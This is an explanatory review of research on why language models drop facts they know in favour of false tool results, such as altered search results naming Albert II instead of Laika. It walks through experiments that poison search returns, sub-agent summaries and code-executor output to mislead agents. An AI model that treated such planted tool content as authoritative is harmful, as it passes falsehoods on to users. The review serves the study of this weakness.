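# Why a False Tool Result Can Displace a Fact a Language Model Knows: Weak Learning and the Effects of Presentation

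## A correct answer lost after a tool call, and two ways to explain it

Large language models can answer many factual questions from their training alone. Most current systems can also call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and base their answers on the results. When a tool's result is wrong and conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model often gives the tool's answer anyway, even on questions it answers correctly without a tool.

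Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 language models in this way. One question was which animal first orbited the Earth. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika, the dog that the Soviet Union launched aboard Sputnik 2 in November 1957. The researchers then gave the models a web search and altered the results to point to Albert II, and several models switched to that answer.

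Albert II was a rhesus macaque that an American V-2 rocket carried to a height of 134 kilometres in June 1949. He was the first mammal in space, but he did not orbit the Earth. The false answer is therefore similar to the true one. The true answer has not changed since 1957, so nobody can defend the switch as an update to newer information.

The models may have switched because they had learned the fact only weakly, so that any contradiction would have displaced it. Or they may have learned it well enough, but given the search result extra weight because of its wording, its apparent source or its arrival as a tool's output. Better training on facts would help with weakly learned ones, but would do much less for a model that accepts almost anything a search engine returns.

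### What the model knows and what the tool adds

A language model uses the text it is given to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in that computation, until the predictions fit the training text. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can answer from those weights without a document or tool. Researchers infer this knowledge from the model's answers because the weights contain no searchable list of facts. The usual evidence is the *no-tool answer*, which the model gives when the conversation contains only the question.

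A tool call takes place inside the same running text. The developer's instructions describe the tool, and the user asks a question. Instead of answering, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and, for a search, a query. The software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as a new message labeled as tool output, called the *tool return*. The model then continues writing, and its next-token probabilities now depend on both the question and the return.

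The same weights produce "Laika" in one conversation and "Albert II" in another, and the added text accounts for the difference. *Task Matters* (2025) uses the common name, *context-memory conflict*, for cases where text in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric beliefs.

Some tool failures are obvious, as when a search service times out or a program crashes and prints an error message. The altered Laika results, by contrast, looked like any other page of results. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how much this difference matters in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents (models that act through tools over several steps) responded as though something had gone wrong 91.3% of the time after an explicit error message, but only 58.8% of the time after a wrong value in the proper format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. With that baseline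 subtracted from both figures, they reacted to a wrong value about half as often as to an error message.

False tool results can greatly reduce task success. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) planted plausible but wrong numbers, labels, table structures and retrieved material in the tool outputs of data-analysis agents. On 118 tasks, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points across three set-ups. But these agents depend on the data their tools return, so the drop shows only that bad data lead to bad results. To find out whether the model had the right answer without the tool, researchers would have to ask it before the tool call.

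### How Yang and colleagues altered the returns

The experiment behind the Laika case used three tools, each with its own kind of task.

For web search, Yang and colleagues used 418 questions from the 21 April 2026 version of FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes (never, slowly or fast). The models wrote their own queries, could search repeatedly and got up to five real results each time. Before the model under test saw the results, another model (GPT-5.6-Luna) rewrote the passages relevant to the answer so that they stated one wrong value, which the researchers had fixed in advance for that question. If no result addressed the answer, GPT-5.6-Luna added the wrong value to the most relevant result. Any result that still contained the correct answer after editing was removed, so a model that searched for the first animal in orbit saw no result that gave Laika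 as the answer.

The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model to which the agent hands part of a job. The task was to summarise three named documents from a collection of 45 scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels. The sub-agent returned only a five-sentence summary of each document. In the altered version, one headline claim was false. The summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

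The third tool, a code executor, ran the model's programs on 300 arithmetic problems, such as the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. The programs ran properly, but the test harness then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed ratio between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems also flipped the sign. With a ratio of 1.05, a true result of 200 could come back as 210, about 190.5, -210 or about -190.5.

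All the rates below are for alterations that the researchers class as plausible. In search, a plausible value is one that was once correct or that a reader could easily confuse with the correct one. The researchers also tested unrelated and invented values.

The study reports two rates. One, the *adoption rate*, is the share of runs with a false answer taken from the tool, out of all runs in which a false result reached the model. A high adoption rate alone proves little, because people give a model a search engine so that it can find out what it does not know. A model that doesn't know who won last week's match has nothing better to go on than the search results. Following the results is also a good habit on average. In the six models that the team later used to test remedies, accuracy averaged 94.2% with correct search results and about 53% with no tool (the second average is calculated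 here from the published scores).

The *override rate* is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool. To identify these items, Yang and colleagues asked each question three times without the tool and counted it as correct if at least two answers were right. In search, the instructions with and without the tool differed only in the line describing it. A separate model classified which answer each response gave, and its adoption labels matched the majority of three human readers in 197 of the 200 search cases checked.

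Override still leaves out some losses, because a model may abandon its correct answer without adopting the false one. It may name a third candidate or decline to answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, sets of linked facts in which the fact that held the answer was wrong. They looked at 267 cases in which the model answered correctly on its own. When given the wrong facts, it answered correctly in only 12.0% of these cases, answered wrongly in 19.9%, and abstained in the remaining two thirds. A count of adopted falsehoods would miss these abstentions.

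### How often correct answers gave way

Averaged over the 14 models, the results of Yang and colleagues under plausible alterations were as follows.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate | 95% interval for override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 52.9–59.8% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14.9–40.7% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 30.4–36.9% |

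Plausible falsehoods in search results displaced more than half of the models' correct answers. The rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it varied about as much between tools for a single model. Muse-Glimmer-30B lost 59.1% of its correct answers to altered search results and only 4.7% to the altered code executor, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.4% to the sub-agent and 59.2% to the code executor. These losses therefore do not seem to come from a fixed tendency to accept whatever any tool returns.

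The three override rates also mean different things. The sub-agent rate has a wide interval because the models could correctly summarise the relevant claim on their own in fewer than a third of cases, which left little data. The code executor rate is based on plenty of data, but it concerns calculation rather than recall. A model that can work out a logarithm doesn't have the answer until it does the calculation, and it may never do so if it sends the expression straight to the executor. The instructions also encouraged this, because they were to use the tool when it was available and to solve the problem directly when it wasn't. An override in this setting may therefore mean that the model skipped a calculation it could have done, rather than that it abandoned a correct answer it already had.

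Search is the cleaner test of learned facts. Pooled over all models, the override rate in search was nearly the same on never-changing questions (53.9%) as on fast-changing ones (56.1%). This suggests that overrides don't happen mainly because models reasonably prefer a search result to their own training on matters that change, such as who holds an office. Adoption rose more between never-changing and fast-changing questions, from 59.7% to 76.6%, largely because models know fewer of the fast-changing answers.

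The override rate varied widely across three extensions to harder tasks. It was 21.4% on arithmetic word problems, 47.3% on questions that require several linked facts, and 91.9% on multiple-choice questions about long documents, where a sub-agent delivered a reading report with one decisive sentence changed. High override can come from weak knowledge as easily as from strong deference, and the models had only 40.3% accuracy on the long-document questions without the report, with four options to choose from. A model that guessed at random would get at least two out of three right about 16% of the time. Some of the answers that counted as known were probably lucky, or were the best of four unappealing options, and a report with any content would be expected to displace them.

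The 14 models did not include the most capable commercial systems of the time, so Yang and colleagues also ran four of those on 90 of the search questions. Override rates were 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 34.9% for Grok 4.6, 36.5% for GPT-5.4 and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are lower than the average of the other 14, but the comparison is loose because the questions were a subset and a single correct no-tool answer was enough to count an item as known. The rates are also too imprecise to rank the four models against each other. Claude Sonnet 5 received altered content on only 54 of the 90 questions, and the 95% interval around its 33.3% runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Still, the results show that the effect persists in stronger models at a non-negligible rate.

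### The answer just before the call

Every override rate so far comes from comparing separate conversations. The model answers "Laika" in one, and in another it searches and answers "Albert II". No one has checked what it would have answered in the second conversation before the results arrived. The instruction to use a tool, or the model's earlier reasoning, could already have changed the answer.

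*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) took the measurement at the right moment, although in a different setting. Its agent, built on Qwen3-VL-30B, answers multiple-choice questions about images and can call six visual tools, including a text reader and an object detector. Immediately before and after each call, the researchers made the model choose one option from what it had so far. They used these forced answers only for analysis and kept them out of the agent's own conversation.

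Of 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% changed a wrong forced answer to a right one and 9.9% changed a right one to a wrong one. The rest did not change whether the answer was right. To find out how false returns contributed to the losses, Liu and colleagues had a model check a sample of 1,000 tool outputs against the images, and it judged 802 of them verifiable. In 309 of these, the tool output was wrong and the answer just before it was right. After the return, 43 of those 309 answers (13.9%) had become wrong.

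This is the most direct evidence that a false return can itself turn a right answer into a wrong one within a single step of a conversation. The 13.9% rate is shaky, and the researchers themselves treat it as a rough estimate. Two runs of the annotating model disagreed on 35% of the sample about whether an output was verifiable or correct. It would also help to know how often right answers change after accurate outputs, since some answers change whatever the tool returns.

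The gap between 13.9% and the 56.4% in search has some obvious causes. The visual tools made their own errors, many of which may have had no bearing on the option the model had chosen, while the search results all targeted the answer. Also, an answer read off a picture is not parametric knowledge, because the model can still look at the picture when the tool output arrives.

### Margin and push

One formula can hold both explanations. Leave aside all answers except two, the true one and the false one that the return carries. Before the return arrives, the model gives the true answer some odds against the false one. If it would produce the true answer with a probability of 90% and the false one with 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is the *margin*. The return then multiplies the odds of the false answer by some factor, and the logarithm of that factor is the *push*. It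 follows that

log-odds of the true answer after the return = margin − push

The false answer becomes the more likely one exactly when the push exceeds the margin.

Logarithms are convenient because they turn the multiplication of odds into addition, so we can sum the effects of several pieces of text. The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds, though. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

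| True answer before | Odds before | Factor in favour of the false answer | Odds after | True answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 20 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 20 | 4.95 to 1 | 83% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 200 | 0.495 to 1 | 33% |

A tool result that makes the false answer 20 times as strong displaces the 90% fact but not the 99% fact. A result that makes it 200 times as strong displaces both.

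Weak learning explains the lost answer by its small margin. In the first row, the tool result has only moderate force, but that is enough to displace the correct answer. The presentation explanation is that the way a false answer is delivered can add to its effect. Suppose that a bare, unattributed statement of the false answer would multiply its odds by 20. The 99% fact survives that. Suppose also that the factor rises to 200 when the same statement arrives as the output of a search tool, in confident prose, which is enough to flip the answer. The extra factor of ten is a *presentation effect*, because only the manner of delivery has changed.

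The formula alone is only a description, since any change from one pair of probabilities to another can be written as a margin and a push, whatever happened inside the model. It becomes a theory only with the further claim that the two can vary separately, so that a given tool result pushes about equally hard against a loosely learned fact and a firmly learned one. That claim may be false. A model could give a contradicting result less weight the firmer its own answer is, and then the push would depend on the margin.

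The separation seems at least workable. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received scientific evidence piece by piece and gave a probability for a hypothesis at each step. The analysis separates each model's starting probability from the sum of its later movements in log-odds, which begins at zero for every model by construction. The non-thinking version of Qwen3 moved furthest in response to the evidence and also scored worst on the accuracy of its probabilities, so being easy to move is a distinct property that is not necessarily good.

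Adding up evidence in log-odds also explains why a model's answer can seem to flip suddenly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence that shifts the log-odds between two interpretations, with each example adding a little less than the one before. The resulting probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A model can therefore receive a good deal of contradictory evidence with no visible change in its answers, then switch after the next piece, even if that piece is no stronger than the earlier ones. In the search experiment, one call can return up to five results, several of them may carry the same false value after editing, and the model may search again. The Laika answer may therefore have changed because of the combined effect of several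 small pieces of evidence.

A second test by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how large a push can get. They took photographs that certainly contained a given object and inserted a text message in place of a detector's output. The model's average probability that the object was visible was 0.993 when the message reported the object and 0.142 when it falsely reported that the detector had found no such object. In odds, that is a fall from about 142 to 1 in favour to about 6 to 1 against, a factor of roughly 860. The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to distrust tool outputs that contradict the image. The averages became 0.991 and 0.461, and the factor shrank to roughly 130. These factors are rough, since they come from averages and include any lift from the true message. Even so, the factor fell to less than a sixth of its earlier size while the photographs and the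 false message stayed the same, so the size of the push depends on more than the false claim.

Pham Van and Tran use a formula of the same shape to give the odds that the supplied text, rather than the model's own knowledge, is right. It starts with a ratio that reflects how often each source is correct, then adjusts it for any evidence that distinguishes the two in the case at hand. Their formula describes what a sensible judge should conclude about the sources, whereas margin and push describe how a model actually answers. A model that always followed its search tool might do well by Pham Van and Tran's standard if the tool were nearly always right, but it would still name Albert II when the tool was wrong.

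In the Laika case, several models ended up with the false answer, so for each of them the push was larger than the margin. A single lost answer doesn't show whether the margin was small or the push was large. A push by a factor of 20 takes a model from 90% on the true answer to 31%, and a push by a factor of 200 takes a model from 99% to 33%. The results are nearly the same, though weak learning explains the first and an unusually strong push explains the second. The no-tool test doesn't separate the two cases either. If its three runs are independent, a model at 90% gets at least two right about 97% of the time, and a model at 99% almost always does, so both are recorded as knowing the answer.

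An average over many questions can't distinguish the two explanations either. Two hypothetical models that always give the more likely answer could both have an override rate of 50% for different reasons. The first assigns 90% probability to the correct answer for half of its facts and 99.9% for the other half, and every false tool result multiplies the odds against the correct answer by 20. It loses only the facts held at 90%. The second assigns 99% to the correct answer for every fact, but half of the false results multiply those odds by 20 and half, because of how they are presented, by 200. It loses only the facts contradicted by the second kind of result.

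## Whether better-known facts resist: frequency, popularity and confidence

If weak learning explains the lost answers, the same false result should displace facts that appeared rarely in training more often than facts that appeared constantly, because the rare facts should have smaller margins. Among the questions a model answers correctly, false results should also displace the answers it gives with a probability of 60% more often than those it gives with 99%.

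This prediction assumes that more exposure produces firmer knowledge and that firmer knowledge resists contradiction. The first assumption has good evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. For each fact, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its object, such as France and Paris. Late in training, the logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. In English, the rule that the model knows any fact with at least 108 such documents was right for 82% of the facts.

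The second link is harder to test because nobody can directly read from the weights how strongly a model has learned a fact. Researchers use indirect measures, and each is incomplete.

### Four stand-ins for learning strength

The most direct stand-in for how well a model knows a fact is how often the fact appears in the training text. Most developers don't release that text, so researchers often count how common the subject's name is in general writing instead. This is a rough guide, because "Jordan" can mean a country, a river or a surname, and a page can mention the country many times without naming its capital. Even an exact count of subject and object together misses what a model learns indirectly. OLMo-7B correctly recalled 384 facts in Catalan whose frequency was below the cut-off that best predicted recall in that language. Liu, Wang and colleagues traced such cases mainly to transfer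 from English, where the same facts were common.

Wikipedia page views, usually called popularity, are a second stand-in. They are available for almost any subject, but they measure human readers' interest rather than exposure in training. For example, a news event can multiply the views of an article about a long-settled matter. Page views are also counted per subject rather than per fact, so a film star's most famous role and an obscure detail about her family may get the same score.

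A third measure is the probability the model gives its own answer when no other text is present. This is the closest of the three to the margin, which compares the true answer with one particular false answer, but it doesn't show how likely the model finds that false answer. Suppose a model gives Warsaw 70% as the capital of Poland. The other 30% could all go to Kraków or be spread over a hundred cities, and a web page that names Kraków could displace Warsaw far more easily in the first case. A model can also be confident and wrong, in which case there is no correct answer to displace.

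Some studies use how often a fact changes as a proxy for how firmly a model has learned it. Training text from different years gives different answers to the question of who leads a country, so a model might learn each answer less firmly than it would learn one that never changed. But a changing fact can also be very famous, and then its popularity suggests that the model learned it firmly, while its changes suggest the opposite.

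### World capitals and the training text

The claim that frequency protects a fact from contradiction goes back to Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. Each prompt states a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asks for the country's capital. A reply containing Warsaw counts as memorised, and one containing London as taken from the prompt.

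The main models in the experiment were from the Pythia family, whose training text, the Pile, is open to search. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and each city appears in the Pile's 210 million documents, separately and together, and sorted the counts into ten equal groups. The results fit the weak-learning explanation. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the true capital despite the false statement. Larger models, up to the limit of 2.8 billion parameters, gave the true capital more often overall. As size increased, resistance to the false statement appeared first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

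The frequency of the false city also mattered. Models were less likely to repeat a common false capital such as Beijing than a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. The explanation doesn't obviously predict this, since a familiar city name should start with better odds as an answer. A possible reason is that the model has also learned that Beijing is the capital of China, so the false statement contradicts two learned facts, while it has learned little about Palikir that would contradict the claim. If so, resistance depends partly on what the model has learned about the false answer, which a count for the true fact alone doesn't measure.

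### The same test on 31 models

The 2023 experiment used two families of small, old models, Pythia and GPT-2. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated it on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, adding the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They kept the prompt template, a false statement about a capital followed by the question, and used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. The newer families' training text is not public, so the researchers replaced the counts from the Pile with a score for how common each country's name is in web pages, Wikipedia and news.

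A model counted as supporting the frequency claim if the rank correlation between a country's score and the share of memorised answers was at least 0.3, and that share was at least five percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both criteria. Another seven showed weaker support, six showed no clear trend and one showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

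| Model | True capital given, rarest tenth of countries | True capital given, most common tenth | Rank correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

The effect can be very large. Pythia-12B kept the true capital about seven times as often for the most common countries as for the rarest. But the effect is absent in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the set.

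Fouilhé and colleagues offer two possible explanations for that absence. Qwen3 models were trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, and with that much text even the capital of an obscure country may be learned well enough that frequency no longer makes a difference. The frequency effect would then be a sign of undertrained knowledge. Alternatively, the score for common names may poorly reflect how common those names were in Qwen3's training data.

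Neither reading is enough on its own, because a poor score or a very large training set should have flattened the trend in the smaller Qwen3 models too. Those models show the trend clearly, with a correlation of 0.68 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-Base-4B, and the developers report the same amount of training text for every size. The first reading works better if size also matters, so that only the larger models store rare capitals as firmly as common ones.

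Qwen3-14B gave the true capital in under 3% of cases in every frequency group, which leaves almost no room for a trend. The facts were still stored, since rewording the question alone brought the true capital back in 95% of cases. If large models do store rare and common capitals equally well, as the first reading supposes, then Qwen3-14B fits the weak-learning explanation poorly, because a single false sentence displaced nearly all of these firmly stored facts. Ministral-3 Instruct 14B also leaves little room for a trend, because it kept the true capital in 80% to 99% of cases in every group except the rarest. Its correlation is therefore near zero, although it did worse on the rarest countries.

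Comparing versions of the same model also suggests that exposure isn't the whole explanation. Developers train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions or to reason. This second stage, called post-training, adds comparatively little to what the model has read about Poland. Yet on questions about capitals, it raised the share of memorised answers by an average of 41.4 percentage points in Ministral-3 Instruct, and lowered it by an average of 13.8 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning and 10.0 points in Qwen3. These shifts probably reflect changes in how far the models follow a statement in the prompt. The tests used plain text prompts without the chat format that post-trained models normally receive, so the size of the shifts may differ in ordinary use.

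### When yielding is only ignorance

A model that repeats the false claim that London is the capital of Poland may have learned the correct answer, Warsaw, or may never have learned it. To find out which, Fouilhé and colleagues measured recall with no false statement in the prompt, by having the model complete sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is". They tested capitals and five other kinds of fact: athletes' sports, books' authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

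Recall rose with size in every family, from 13% to 53% in Pythia and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 base models. GPT-2 and all Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters scored zero when asked who wrote a book. When these models repeated a false author from the prompt, they were not abandoning a fact they could recall, but a study without the baseline would have wrongly concluded that they abandon what they know very readily. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so most of the yielding in those two groups involves facts that the model can recall.

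Part of the frequency effect for capitals could still come from capitals the model doesn't know. The baseline is an average over countries, and neither this study nor the original one restricted the frequency analysis to capitals the model could name. If a model fails on 15% of capitals and all of these belong to the rarest countries, they fill the bottom tenth and half of the next. But in the larger Pythia models the trend continues well above that point. In Pythia-12B the share of true capitals rises from 16.1% in the third tenth to 37.7% in the fifth and 74.5% in the top tenth. Known facts therefore probably do differ in how well they resist, at least in this family.

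A model may have learned something about a fact even when it can't produce the answer. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct answer and to a random false one. Every model favoured the correct answer at least half the time on every kind of fact. They take this as a sign that the weights favour the correct answer even where free recall fails. Results near half are weak evidence for this, because guessing would also be right half the time.

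### Confidence and the size of the error

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested answer probability directly. They gave six models 1,294 questions on drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a passage in which they had altered the answer. When the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

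For the three models that allowed access to token probabilities, the share of answers that followed the passage fell in all six subject areas as the probability of the model's own answer rose. The slopes of the fitted lines ran from −0.1 to −0.45, so when the model's own answer was 10 percentage points more probable, the share that followed the passage was 1 to 4.5 points lower.

Slopes this shallow are compatible with a theory in which the margin decides the outcome, because the margin-and-push formula can produce them when the push is large. Suppose that all the probability not on the model's own answer is on the false one, and that each passage multiplies the odds of the false answer by 20. A line fitted through ten equal steps of probability then has a slope of about −0.40. If the factor is 200, the slope is only about −0.06 (both figures are calculated here). In both cases the true curve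 is nearly flat over most of the range and drops steeply close to certainty, which a straight-line fit doesn't show.

The probabilities are an imperfect measure of knowledge. GPT-4o gave its answers to the questions about names an average probability of 0.85, but only 44.5% of them were right. On news, only 8.8% were right, so the slope for news mostly describes how it gives up wrong answers. The effect of confidence also depended partly on the prompt. When the prompt invited GPT-4 to use its own judgment, it followed the passages less often, and its confidence made more difference, than when the prompt told it to rely strictly on the text.

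Even so, the probabilities held useful information that the models' answers did not reflect. Wu and colleagues tried a correction that compared the model's answers with and without the passage and kept whichever had the higher probability relative to the usual range for answers of its kind. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where either the model or the passage was right. But it also raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o rejected a correct passage in favour of its own wrong answer, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

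The same experiment varied the size of the error. It changed numbers in the passage to between a tenth and ten times the true value, and shifted dates by up to a century. Replacements for places and names ranged from plausible to absurd. Miami, for example, could become nearby Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole or the comical Miameme. The further the false answer was from the true one, the less often models followed it. Claude Opus followed false passages about 30% less than GPT-4o at the same distance.

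The formula predicts this if an absurd answer starts with much lower odds than a believable one. Comparisons between facts can therefore mislead, since two facts that a model has learned equally well can be displaced at different rates if the false answer chosen for one is more believable.

Another measure of confidence gave a much less encouraging result. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question ten times, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated how widely they were spread. If weak knowledge gives way easily, widely spread answers should shift further when the model reads a passage. In Llama-2, on facts that change over time, the correlation between spread and shift was 0.003, which is effectively no relationship. A wide spread shows that the model is unsure, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving the passage's answer.

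### Facts that change

That study was mainly about changeability, and its main result was unexpected. Marjanović and colleagues used questions about three kinds of facts: static facts, with no edits in the relevant Wikidata record; changing facts, with up to 23 edits; and disputed facts, on which Wikipedia editors had repeatedly reversed each other's changes. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered each question first without a passage and then with one that stated either the original answer or a replacement. A model counted as persuaded if its answer matched the passage only when the passage was provided.

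| Kind of fact | Llama-2 persuaded | Mistral persuaded | Qwen2 persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Changing | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Disputed | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

All three models were persuaded most often about facts that never change. Llama-2 moved less towards the passage on changing facts with more edits (correlation −0.27). The correlation for the subject's page views was 0.10, which is weak and opposite in sign to what weak learning predicts. In the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), a co-author of the study, calls changeability the strongest and most consistent sign that a model will resist, ahead of popularity.

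If competing answers in the training text make a fact weak, changing facts should have been the easiest to displace, but they were not. To look for the reason, Marjanović and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave the passage's answer before it was shown the passage. That probability was lower for changing and disputed facts than for static ones. A model may split its probability among three former office-holders and give almost none to a fourth name, the one in the passage. The model is then uncertain, but its margin against the fourth name is large. The result therefore fits the formula, although it contradicts the simpler idea that an uncertain model's answer is easy to change.

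The study provides less evidence about how models lose a correct answer. Without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and changing questions correctly, so in most persuaded cases the passage replaced a wrong answer or a guess. The rates also combine passages that stated the original answer with passages that stated the replacement. A passage about a changing fact may be harder to use, for instance because it also names earlier office-holders. Together, the predictors, including edits, popularity and the spread of answers, explained about 14% of the variation in how far Llama-2's answers moved.

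In Yang and colleagues' web-search experiment, by contrast, adoption was higher for fast-changing facts than for never-changing ones, but override stayed above one half in every group. The gap in adoption was wider for the sub-agent's summaries. The six models used to test remedies adopted false claims in 25.8% of summaries of papers published before their training ended and in 58.2% of summaries of papers published afterwards.

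These gaps in adoption mostly follow what the models know, so they are weak evidence of how firmly the models know it. Override is high in every group of search questions, perhaps because the facts that pass the no-tool test are about equally well learned, whether or not they change. Or the search results may influence the models so strongly that moderate differences in learning hardly matter. The override rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

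With the altered code executor, override did vary among problems that models could solve unaided. It was lower for addition and modulo (the remainder after a division) than for exponentiation and logarithms. This suggests that answers to easier problems are more resistant. But a wrong sum is also easier to spot than a wrong logarithm, so the difference may arise because models check the tool's result, not because they hold the answer more firmly.

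### What else comes with popularity

The correlations partly support the weak-learning explanation. Higher frequency is associated with greater resistance for capitals in just over half of the 31 models, and higher confidence is associated with less yielding in the three models where Wu and colleagues could measure it. Changeability has the opposite of the predicted effect in one study and little visible effect on override in another. Even a perfect correlation would not establish the cause, because facts that appear often in training differ from rare facts in several other ways.

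A fact's age can affect both how often it appears and how varied its sources are. A capital that has been the same for centuries appears in both old books and recent news, while a new one appears only in recent text. A model may resist a false claim about the old capital because the correct answer appeared so often in its training data, or because so many kinds of sources from so many years agree. Counting documents doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

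Models also learn more related facts about popular subjects. A model trained on a lot of text about France has learned that the Louvre, the Élysée Palace and the French parliament are in Paris. A false sentence that names Lyon as the capital conflicts with these facts, and any of them could help the true answer survive, even if the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" was rare in training. For a small country, the model may have learned little more than the name of the capital. The comparison between Beijing and Palikir suggests that knowledge about the false answer matters in a similar way.

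Familiar names can also affect how well a model uses the text in front of it. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects and made fictitious versions, keeping the structure but replacing the people, places, companies, dates and numbers with invented ones. Nine models answered matching questions about both versions. When the answer depended on the replaced details, all nine did worse at reasoning about the fictitious version, by up to 15.7 percentage points on some kinds of question. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points even on questions whose answers the document stated outright.

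When the models failed on the invented documents, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so the stored fact was not simply overriding the text. The models may have done better on the real documents partly because memory supplied or confirmed an answer that the text also contained. But if familiar names also make a text easier to use, they help a false passage about a famous subject as well as the stored fact it contradicts. Popularity would then increase both the margin and the push, and a weak correlation between popularity and resistance could result from two strong effects that partly cancel out.

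Well-known and obscure facts can also differ in the false alternatives used to test them, which the experimenter usually chooses. A famous event often has many similar alternatives, such as the other animals that flew on rockets before and after Laika. For an obscure event, the experimenter may have to use a less similar one. The experiments on capitals partly control for this by pairing every country with nearly every other capital, so common and rare countries have almost the same list of false cities. The cities still aren't equally believable, since Bratislava is a more plausible capital for Hungary than for Peru.

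Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. A firmer test would use facts of the same kind, with the same number of related facts and equally plausible false answers, and vary only how often each fact appears in the model's training data. Nobody can change how famous a real city like Warsaw is, so this test requires inventing facts and training a model on them.

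## Training experiments that set how well a fact is learned

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. No earlier training text had mentioned Zorvathine, so the researchers controlled all the training text about it. An experimenter can randomly choose which invented facts appear often in training and which appear rarely, so that the two groups differ in fame, age or the believability of their false alternatives only by chance. If models then abandoned the rarely mentioned facts more easily when given the same false claim, the difference in training would be the cause, which a correlation with popularity or confidence can't show.

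Experimenters can vary how often a fact appears in training, how many wordings it appears in, and how many related facts the model learns with it. The sentence about Zorvathine could appear ten times or ten thousand times. They could also reword it, turn it into a question and answer, or describe an engineer who melts a Zorvathine vessel by filling it with liquid nitrogen. They could add where miners find the metal and what factories make from it. All three tend to increase together in ordinary text, but an experiment can increase one and hold the others fixed.

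### Repetition and varied wording

A model can remember part of a text for a long time after seeing it only a few times. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted invented paragraphs while they trained PaLM-8B, a Google model, on unrelated material. Once the paragraphs stopped appearing, the model forgot quickly at first, then more slowly. After only 10 presentations of a paragraph, it still predicted some of the key words 10,000 training steps later.

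A model can learn to predict the words of a paragraph without being able to use the facts in it. For the model to learn to use them, the wording in its training text has to vary. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and varied them by using several templates, replacing pronouns with full names and shuffling the sentences. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, wanted a similar set of biographies from which a model would learn to use facts flexibly. They found that random sentence order was critical and that some variety of wording was also necessary.

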